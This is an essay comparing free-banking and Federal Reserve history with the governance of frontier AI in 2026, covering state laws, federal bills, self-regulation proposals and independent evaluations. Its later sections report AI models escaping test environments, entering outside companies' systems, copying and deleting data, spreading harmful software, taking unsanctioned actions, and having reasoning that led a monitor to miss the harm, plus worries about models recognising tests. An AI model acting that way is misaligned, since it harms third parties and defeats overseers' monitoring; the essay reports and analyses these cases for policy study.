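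The Fed ended the autumn shortages. Interest rates stopped jumping every harvest, and Friedman and Schwartz praised the Fed's management of the 1920s. But about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Wicker counts five major panics in the first three years of the Depression, more than in the entire period from 1873 to 1907.

Bordo gives several reasons why the lender of last resort did so little. The act limited what banks could borrow against, mostly to short-term business and farm loans and government securities, and many banks in trouble had too little of either. Banks outside the Federal Reserve System could not borrow at all. Banks that could borrow were afraid to, because depositors might take it as a sign of weakness. Officials saw low interest rates and little borrowing and concluded that money was already plentiful. The regional Federal Reserve Banks also failed to cooperate.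 In March 1933 the New York Fed was running short of gold and asked the Chicago Fed to exchange gold for government securities, and Chicago refused.

The border between the Atlanta and St. Louis Federal Reserve districts ran through Mississippi, which allows a test of last-resort lending. Atlanta lent generously to banks facing runs, and St. Louis did not. Gary Richardson and William Troost found that banks in the St. Louis half of the state failed much more often. This comparison is stronger than most in this section because it covers the same years in both halves, which had the same state laws and similar economies.

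The comparison between Atlanta and St. Louis also bears on whether gold forced the Fed to keep money tight. Barry Eichengreen and others hold that it did, because a looser policy would have drained the Fed's gold. Selgin and colleagues cite later studies against this, including estimates by Bordo and others that the Fed could have bought enough securities to stop the collapse without endangering the dollar's link to gold. Atlanta lent freely under the same gold standard as St. Louis, so gold cannot be the whole explanation. Still, a regional bank could draw gold from the rest of the system, which the country as a whole could not do.

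Lawrence White, replying to O'Driscoll in the centenary debate, points out that clearing houses had acted as lenders of last resort before 1914, and that the Fed took over that role. Friedman and Schwartz found that the Fed then did less to contain the panics of the early 1930s than the clearing houses had done in 1893 and 1907. On this view, the Fed failed to lend after displacing the clearing houses, which would have lent.

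### The calm after deposit insurance

Federal deposit insurance began on January 1, 1934, and bank runs nearly disappeared for about 40 years. Selgin and colleagues credit the insurance and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender that bought $1.1 billion of stock in some 6,500 banks between March 1933 and May 1934. They give the Fed little credit. It is hard to divide the credit so exactly, because the government made several other major changes within about two years. It closed every bank for a holiday and reopened the sound ones, took the dollar off gold, separated commercial from investment banking, and let the Fed lend against a wider range of assets.

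The calm came from public institutions, whichever of them deserves the credit, and not from competition among banks. That counts in favor of central control, though not of central issuance, since the government could have insured deposits at banks that issued their own notes. The new arrangements also had drawbacks. Congress dropped double liability, so owners had less to lose if their banks failed. The studies of bank insurance described earlier found that it usually makes banking riskier, and American experience after 1970 gives some support to that finding. Between January 1985 and May 1991, the Fed regularly lent to banks that supervisors expected to fail, and 90 percent of those banks failed soon afterwards.

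Insurance also protects only the firms it covers. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and a fund that held its debt, the Reserve Primary Fund, had to cut its share price from $1 to 97 cents. Investors pulled money out of similar funds for several days, until the Treasury guaranteed the funds. Like the trust companies of 1907, these funds did something close to banking but were outside the scheme that protected banks.

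### Has the Fed done better than what it replaced?

*Has the Fed been a failure?* is the most thorough comparison of the American economy before and after 1914. Selgin and colleagues used published research and their own estimates to measure inflation, output stability, recessions and panics. The study's earlier period is the national banking era, so better results in that period would not be evidence for free banking.

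| Measure | Before the Fed | Whole Fed era | Since 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly inflation | About zero | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Variation in inflation | 8.3% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Variation in output, traditional estimates | 5.1% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Variation in output, Romer's estimates | 2.7% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Variation in output, Balke and Gordon's estimates | 4.3% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

The inflation figures cover 1875 to 2010, and the output figures cover 1869 to 2009. Variation means the standard deviation, which for output is measured around the long-run trend.

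The biggest change was in prices. Goods that cost $100 in 1790 cost $108 in 1913 and $2,422 in 2008. Before 1914 a rise in prices was usually followed by a fall, so a lender could guess roughly what a dollar would buy in 30 years. Since the Second World War inflation has become steadier from one quarter to the next, but price rises are no longer reversed. Selgin and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion. By their measure, uncertainty about prices five years ahead is lower since the war (0.23 against 0.35), and it is higher only at longer horizons (1.14 against 0.84 at 30 years).

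The estimates of output differ because the early records mostly cover commodities such as crops and metals. Commodity output swings more than total output, about two and a third times as much between 1947 and 1985. Christina Romer corrected for this and found that the economy was about as steady before 1914 as after 1947. Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon added direct figures for construction, transport and communications and found that the postwar economy was clearly steadier. A later study of 53 data series found either no change or an economy a third more volatile after the war, depending on the method. In all three estimates in the table, output looks less steady over the whole Fed era than before it, because of the years between 1915 and 1946.

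Recessions are similarly hard to measure. Joseph Davis, using new figures for industrial production, found no clear difference between the national banking era and the postwar period in how often recessions came or how long they lasted. He put the recession of 1873 at two years, not the official five and a half, which had made the old system look very bad.

If output has been steadier since the Second World War, the Fed may not be the reason. Taxes and welfare payments now cushion recessions automatically. Selgin and colleagues also estimate that supply shocks, such as bad harvests, which a central bank can do little about, explain 87 percent of the unpredictable movement in output one year ahead before 1914 and 46 percent after the war. Three years ahead, the gap is narrower, at 89 and 73 percent. They argue that the postwar economy had better luck. That may be right, but their method infers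 the shocks from the same output figures that historians dispute.

Several economists accept much of the evidence but draw a different lesson. In an invited reply, *The Federal Reserve (almost) 100*, Meltzer (2012) finds two periods of steady growth and low inflation, 1923 to 1928 and 1985 to 2003. In both, the Fed behaved as if it were following a rule. Bordo adds the 1950s to the good years and says most historians think the Fed has learned from its mistakes. He thinks the United States needed a better central bank and that Warburg's plan would probably have prevented the panics of the 1930s. According to a post in Institutional Economics' *Central Bankers Behaving Badly and Not So Badly*, Fed policy has varied so much since 1914 that the Fed's existence explains little.

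The strongest objection to the price comparison is that the gold standard explains the stable prices before 1914 better than the absence of a central bank does. Prices in that period were stable in Britain, which had a central bank, as well as in the United States, which did not. The two worst bursts of American inflation after 1914 came between 1917 and 1919 and after 1971, when the government loosened the link to gold. O'Driscoll, who favors free banking, concedes that he knows of no case where it succeeded without gold or a similar anchor.

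### Why governments centralized

Governments centralized note issue for at least two reasons besides monetary stability, the reason supporters of central banks usually give. The first was to raise money for the state. In 1694 the Bank of England raised £1.2 million and lent it to William III, and Parliament repeatedly extended its charter in return for further loans. The National Banking Acts created buyers for Union bonds. Of the 60 or so episodes of free banking that Schuler counted, nine ended because the government openly wanted the profit from issuing notes. Sweden's was one of them, despite its clean record.

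Established banks also gained. Napoleon owned stock in the Bank of France when he took away its rivals' right to issue notes in 1803. O'Driscoll describes the Federal Reserve Act as the work of an alliance between large banks and Progressive reformers, neither of whom wanted more competition. But banks did not always want centralization. According to the OCC, Hugh McCulloch, the first Comptroller of the Currency, had come to Washington as president of the Bank of Indiana to fight the national banking bill.

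Schuler attributes the end of more free banking episodes to economic theory than to revenue and crises combined. His count is a rough guide, because he assigns one main cause to each episode for simplicity and sympathizes with free banking. In Britain in 1844 and the United States in 1913, governments did want stability. Peel's government believed the Currency School, and the panic of 1907 had done serious damage. O'Driscoll himself treats the Fed as an exception to the usual pattern because the federal government did not need the money.

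These motives also affect the evidence. Governments tended to centralize after a panic or during a war, so the years just before the change were often unusually bad for the old system and the years just after were often unusually bad for the new one. The Fed opened in November 1914, three months after war began in Europe, and by 1917 it was creating money to help the Treasury pay for American involvement. Prices rose by 15 to 18 percent a year between 1917 and 1920.

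It would be unfair to blame all of that on central banking. The Union also printed money to pay for part of the Civil War, and it had no central bank. Selgin and colleagues' pre-Fed figures start no earlier than 1869, so their table includes both world wars but not the Civil War. Prices did eventually come back down after the Civil War, as they never fully did after 1945, which counts in favor of the older system.

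The economy and the data changed too. The economist Scott Sumner, in Cato Unbound's *The Fed Was a Mistake. But Now That We Have It…* (2013), agrees that the Fed's record on prices is poor but warns that the figures before 1913 are less complete. A commentator on Econlib (2010) adds that what the country produces, and how, has changed greatly since 1907. Most important for banking, people came to hold their money mainly as deposits. In 1842 runs were usually on notes, and by 1907 they were on deposits. The laws of 1844 and 1863 concentrated on notes, so the clearest effect of centralization is that notes became safer. Its effect on panics is much less clear, and the Mississippi banks are better evidence on that than any comparison between half-centuries.

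## How frontier AI is governed in December 2026

None of the main American proposals would limit frontier AI development to a single organization, as Britain and the United States eventually limited bank notes to a single issuer. American developers work under a mixture of the other regimes. Three states have passed rules for large developers. Federal officials have decided what happens to particular models through negotiation, with no law setting out the process. Congress is considering bills that would give the government power to approve or block models, while some officials and companies want the industry to regulate itself under a government supervisor.

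### Published rules in three states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

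New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration. The office that will run the scheme is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks.

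Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These laws come closest to American free banking, because officials cannot turn away a company that meets the published conditions. But free banks had to put up bonds as security, whereas California and New York require no security from developers and rely on fines. For a company just large enough to fall under New York's law, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

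The duty to report is also narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York definitions require either actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A model that broke out of a test environment and hurt nobody might go unreported. Free banking laws had an earlier trigger, a single unpaid note.

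Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California carries out its law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Congress could still limit that influence. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June, might have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

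### Approval by negotiation

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let federal agencies assess new models for national security risks before release, but it does not authorize mandatory licensing. That same month, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the letter as the first direct use of American export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

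*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the controls forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, which it had already released, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. By the end of July, the government had lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

The letter did not contradict the order, because the Commerce Department's power to decide which goods and technology may go abroad comes from other laws. Those laws were an indirect way to decide whether a model was safe enough to offer at all, and they gave developers no published standard to meet.

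In practice this was entry by permission, although the permission came after release and one company at a time. The legislatures that granted bank charters before 1837 also decided case by case, but they at least voted on each charter. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the government's new process remained confidential. That month five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its oversight, which Kirsten Gillibrand's office described as unpredictable, with opaque standards (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

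The informal approach did show that the government can stop a model quickly. This worked because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on computers it controlled and could switch the model off. The same letter to the developer of an open-weight model would not have stopped the copies people had already downloaded.

Since then the White House has moved toward relying on promises from the companies. On September 29, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a safety accord that carries no penalties, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). In October, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

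The accord had no dates until the SI Force met the companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

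The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may lose next year's contract to a rival. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar point in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too. The bankers of the New York Clearing House had a stronger reason to be strict because they shared any loss.

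Voluntary promises also leave out companies that did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft, which build large models too, are not among the six.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would put federal oversight into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in Transformer, a newsletter that favors strong regulation.

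| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Release of a model | Needs approval first | Government can block it | Must meet federal standards; government can block it |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
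| Closest banking regime | Entry by permission | Open entry under fixed rules | Fixed rules, with close supervision |

The MONITOR Act differs from the others in what happens when the regulator does nothing. An unexamined model stays off the market under an approval rule, but it can be released if the government only has the power to block it.

Suppose 25 models a year need testing and the testers can manage ten. An approval rule leaves 15 models waiting, some of them probably harmless. A blocking rule allows those 15 to be released untested, and one of them might be dangerous. More testers would improve either outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different plan, under which a federal agency would test models before release. It argues that the requirement would be only as effective as the staff and tools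 of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates models. It also argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, and it goes furthest on testing and liability. The evaluators would test models before companies use them internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so the firm that caused a failure would bear more of its cost.

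The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources the developer puts into them. No bank charter had limits like these. The closest precedent is the limit on banknotes in Peel's Act of 1844, which the government had to lift in three panics. That limit was written into the statute, whereas CAISI could presumably adjust its own, which would make mistakes easier to correct but also invite lobbying.

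Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Sara Jacobs's office says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the emergency power is for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and that the bill would also impose civil penalties.

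The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when it had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) described a version that required large developers to follow a published safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, pass an independent audit each year and join a public register. Penalties could reach $10 million a day, far above the state fines. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Democrats will control Congress from January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

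### A FINRA for frontier AI

Another group of proposals would create a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, the SRO for securities brokers.

Google proposed such a body for AI in June 2026 and called it a FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded, federally supervised standards body to be working before the end of the year. Thomas, who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would answer to the SEC.

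Thomas fills in details that these plans mostly leave out. Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. A data center of 10,000 chips, each sustaining a quadrillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that threshold. The supervising agency would update the threshold, because members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Thomas would build the agency around part of CAISI.

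Members would elect the board's industry governors. Independent governors, with no material business ties to a member, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

The organization would draft rules, but none could take effect without the supervisor's approval. If the members wrote weak rules and then stopped, the supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Staff would audit developers from the choice of training data onward. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone deployed it, even inside the company that made it. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

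A company might join a body like this and still need its approval before releasing each model, so Thomas's plan combines self-regulation with prior approval. The banking equivalent is a clearing house that inspects every batch of notes before they circulate.

Open-weight models need separate treatment, because their developers may be abroad and have little reason to comply. Thomas would put the duty on whoever deploys the model in the United States. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Companies could deploy an open-weight model only if it was registered, and would have to declare that they had not retrained it to weaken its safeguards.

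The usual objection to any such body is that the industry would capture it. Thomas answers that independent governors would hold the majority and that developers would want the rules enforced against their rivals. Rivalry did help in banking, since banks returned each other's notes without being told to. But competitors can also agree on rules that suit all of them, as the Scottish banks did when they lobbied for the Act of 1765. Anthropic has already drafted and circulated a bill for its own industry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the leaked bill was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model.

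Thomas's method of choosing governors has a weakness of this kind. A new independent governor would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. On a board with ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate they expected to be strict. Thomas wants this rule so that the industry will respect its overseers. The supervisor could veto a bad choice but could not appoint a candidate the industry governors had rejected.

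Advocacy groups oppose letting companies write the rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organizations sent Senate leaders a letter asking Congress to make audits mandatory and independent and to give the government the power to set binding standards. Thomas's main reply is that Congress does not let federal agencies pay the roughly $1 million a year he estimates a good AI engineer earns, while a private body could charge the industry for it. His levy would fall on providers of computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share.

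Cooperating on safety also carries legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

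Whatever the merits of the suit, an agreement to go slower can protect the public, but it can also protect the companies from competition, and outsiders may struggle to tell which was the aim. Boston's banks could have had the same two motives when they agreed to refuse country notes. Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety work. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary body exempt from antitrust liability.

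### The case for licensing and the case against it

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) argue for stronger oversight. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them, safeguards against misuse are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread beyond its developer's control. Each of these problems makes it risky to wait for harm and then punish it, so they suggest that governments consider requiring licenses. OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models in the same period, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington research center. CSIS describes a later political shift away from such controls and toward published safety frameworks, the approach that the states have taken.

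Supporters of licensing often compare AI to drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) examines the comparison and defines approval regulation as a rule that a company must run experiments of a certain standard before the government will license its product. Drug trials therefore keep bad drugs off the market and also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise pay for.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug approval model transfers simply to AI. A pill has a fixed formula, but developers keep updating an AI model and customers connect it to new tools, so it is hard to define the regulated product. Drug trials estimate known kinds of harm to the people who take the drug, whereas some AI harms may be impossible to put odds on and can spread to people who never used the product. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that train, adapt and deploy a model. Carpenter and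 Ezell conclude that regulators should learn from lighter rules and better tests, which may make approval more workable later.

This is a strong objection to copying the FDA's procedures, but a weaker one to requiring permission. If harms can spread to bystanders and nobody can estimate them, there is more reason to check a model before release, even though the regulator will learn less from the check than it would from a drug trial. The hard part is deciding what result should count as a pass. A regulator that cannot decide this may end up approving companies it knows, as legislatures did with bank charters.

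Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the cost of training a model with given abilities keeps falling, so a licensing authority would have to monitor more and more people with enough computing power to train one. Suppose matching a certain model costs $100 million today and the cost falls by three quarters every year. After three years it is about $1.6 million, within reach of many small firms. A license could delay the spread of that ability but not prevent it for long.

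They also think licensing would make AI more fragile. If only a few companies could get licenses, many products would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect all of them at once. They would rather strengthen the defenses of possible targets, such as email systems and social media. The Illinois banks had a similar shared weakness in their southern bonds, but it came partly from the state's own rules, and open entry did not prevent it.

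The cost argument is most persuasive for models well behind the frontier. A new frontier model still takes a huge data center, so a regulator would have few companies to watch. Even a delay of a year or two could give others time to prepare defenses, though how useful it is depends on how quickly those defenses improve.

Advocates of open-weight models add that licensing would hurt these models most. A company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers and promise to fix problems after release, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, so it might never get approval. Users would then lose models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines without depending on a few suppliers.

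Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that regulators should look at marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. If 100 attackers in a year would succeed without the model and 103 with it, only the extra three count against releasing it. They found that the research available then was not good enough to measure marginal risk for many kinds of misuse. Models have become far more capable since, so marginal risk may be much larger now, but the method still applies.

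Thomas's register is meant to keep open-weight models available while testing them. It would work best on companies, because they use cloud services that a regulator can inspect. He concedes that no rule will stop a determined individual from getting a foreign model, but he expects business use to account for most of the volume and much of the risk.

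## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Proposals for governing AI borrow from drug approval and securities regulation but rarely from the history of banks that issued private money. No published work appears to apply the free banking record to AI. Several writers have applied it to newer kinds of money, and in 2021 it became part of the policy debate over stablecoins.

### Electronic cash and stablecoins

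In 1996 Dwyer noted similarities between free bank notes and some forms of electronic money, which companies were then trying out as a substitute for cash. In a 2018 article for the Richmond Fed, Fessenden asked how closely the era matched the decentralized competition between currencies that some supporters of cryptocurrency want.

Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. In *Taming Wildcat Stablecoins* (2021), Gary Gorton, the economist who had analyzed old note prices, and Jeffery Zhang argued that private money works only when people accept it at face value with no questions asked. Free bank notes often failed that test, and Gorton and Zhang expected stablecoins to fail it too and suffer runs. They proposed regulating issuers as banks or having the central bank issue a digital currency. *The Last Word on Stablecoins and Free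 Banking* explains their objection as a concern that users would have to keep checking whether each issuer could pay.

Critics have disputed the history behind this comparison. AIER agrees that Michigan's first free banking system was a disaster, but the wildcat period there lasted less than a year. The Cato Institute denies that banks before the Civil War went wrong because the states hardly regulated them. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, compares free banking laws with the laws that let anyone form a corporation by meeting set criteria. Today, by contrast, a regulator can refuse a charter to a bank it thinks might fail. The critics are right that Michigan was unusual. Gorton and Zhang's worry about runs has better support, given what happened in Indiana in 1854 and Illinois in 1861.

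A stablecoin closely resembles a bank note because each is a promise to pay a fixed sum, backed by assets that may lose value. The debate over stablecoins is therefore mostly about which states' experience of free banking is the fairest precedent. An AI model carries no such promise, and it is less clear that the restraints on banks have any equivalent in AI.

Writers who compare AI with banking draw on periods after free banking. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), an opinion article in West Hawaii Today, warns that a few AI companies have become too important for governments to let collapse. In September 2026, Dario Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) draws on commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet.

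### How soon a dangerous model shows

At a note exchange, a bank's rivals held its notes and could see within weeks whether it had issued too many. An AI developer's rivals can test a model that is on sale, but they cannot see how the developer trained it, what it does inside the company, or how often the company's monitors miss something. So detecting problems in these areas depends on outsiders whom the developer chooses to let in.

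METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning model behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

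Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. That reason will hold only until the models become more capable. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

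Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar doubts among its limitations. Models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes. A Michigan wildcat bank also prepared for inspection, by hiding nails under a layer of silver, but it could not use the nails to pay a rival bank that presented its notes and asked for coin.

In March, METR (2026) judged the risk from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. It knew of minor misbehavior that the company's checks had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Noteholders tested new banks in a similar way, but this kind of evidence is available only after a model is released, too late to help anyone decide whether to release it.

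Outsiders have since gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

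METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from learning confidential details that would speed up their work. Competition therefore limits what outsiders can see here, whereas competition at the note exchange exposed a bank.

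A more basic problem is that AI risk is harder to measure than a bank's debts. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an OpenAI incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, such as anything that would help an attacker. Under free banking, a bank's rivals could see how much it owed at the exchange and didn't have to interpret a written account of its soundness.

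### Harm to outsiders in 2026

The clearest evidence that AI can harm people who have no dealings with the developer comes from the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how Claude models got into the systems of three outside organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Meta reported a similar case on August 5, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

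Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own. All four took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published harmful software that reached 15 outside systems.

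The fourth incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, a long delay compared with the weekly note exchange. Audits before release had given no warning, and the company's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. One type of monitor would also have missed the worst case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

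In nine of the 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and said that no harm resulted.

The models in these tests were asked to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic ships with its public models. The company thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. So the incidents are poor evidence of how often a released model would do this, but they show that a developer's mistake can affect companies that never bought its product.

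### Switching provider and recalling a model

Subscribers who lose trust in one company's model can switch to another's, so developers have a reason to please their customers. Noteholders had stronger protection, because once they redeemed their notes for coin they no longer depended on the bank. Canceling an AI subscription does not undo what the model has already done. The organizations whose systems the models entered had even less power than subscribers, because the tests did not involve them as customers.

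Noteholders never gained from a bank's weakness, but some AI customers, such as criminals, may also prefer a model without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking and in biology that could also be used to cause harm.

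Withdrawal can work faster for models that run on the developer's computers than it did in banking, though here the developer withdraws the product. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

### Who pays for the damage

A bank owed its noteholders the face value of their notes whether its managers had been reckless or unlucky, and the Ayr Bank's partners were liable for that debt with their own estates. An AI developer's shareholders, by contrast, normally risk only what they paid for their shares. In the United States, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

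Proving fault may be hard when several companies are involved. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta's model reached the internet on its own. In a statement in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta attributed the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company. A court could reasonably divide the blame between Meta and Irregular, but a victim would have to pay lawyers in the meantime.

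The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act would remove part of this difficulty. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, sold after December 9, 2026, and does not require proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under it, so the organizations harmed in this year's tests could not have used it.

Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion can save $1 billion by skipping a safety measure, and skipping it creates a 1 percent chance of $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society loses. The owners can lose at most $20 billion, so their expected loss is $200 million and they come out $800 million ahead. If the possible damage were only $10 billion, the company could pay for all of it. Liability is a good restraint on harms of the size seen in 2026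 but not on a catastrophe. Duncan and Nolan's point about partners who had already lost most of their wealth applies to AI developers too.

Insurance could fill some of the gap, and a high premium for a careless developer would be a warning, like the discount on a doubtful bank's notes. But note brokers had many banks to compare and a steady record of redemptions, while insurers have little experience of serious AI accidents. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. This suggests that some insurers would rather avoid the risk than price it. Policies also have limits, so they would leave the largest losses uncovered.

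### The size of the possible loss

Rolnick and Weber estimate that noteholders in their four states lost $1.6 million. Adding the most that Illinois noteholders could have lost brings the total to about $5 million over a quarter century. Prices have risen roughly fortyfold since then, so that is about $200 million in today's money.

By comparison, a risk is catastrophic under California's SB 53 if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A single $1 billion loss would be five times the loss from all those failed notes. No AI incident on that scale has happened, and the harm to outside organizations in this year's tests was far smaller. Comparing a recorded loss with a feared one therefore overstates how much worse AI has been so far.

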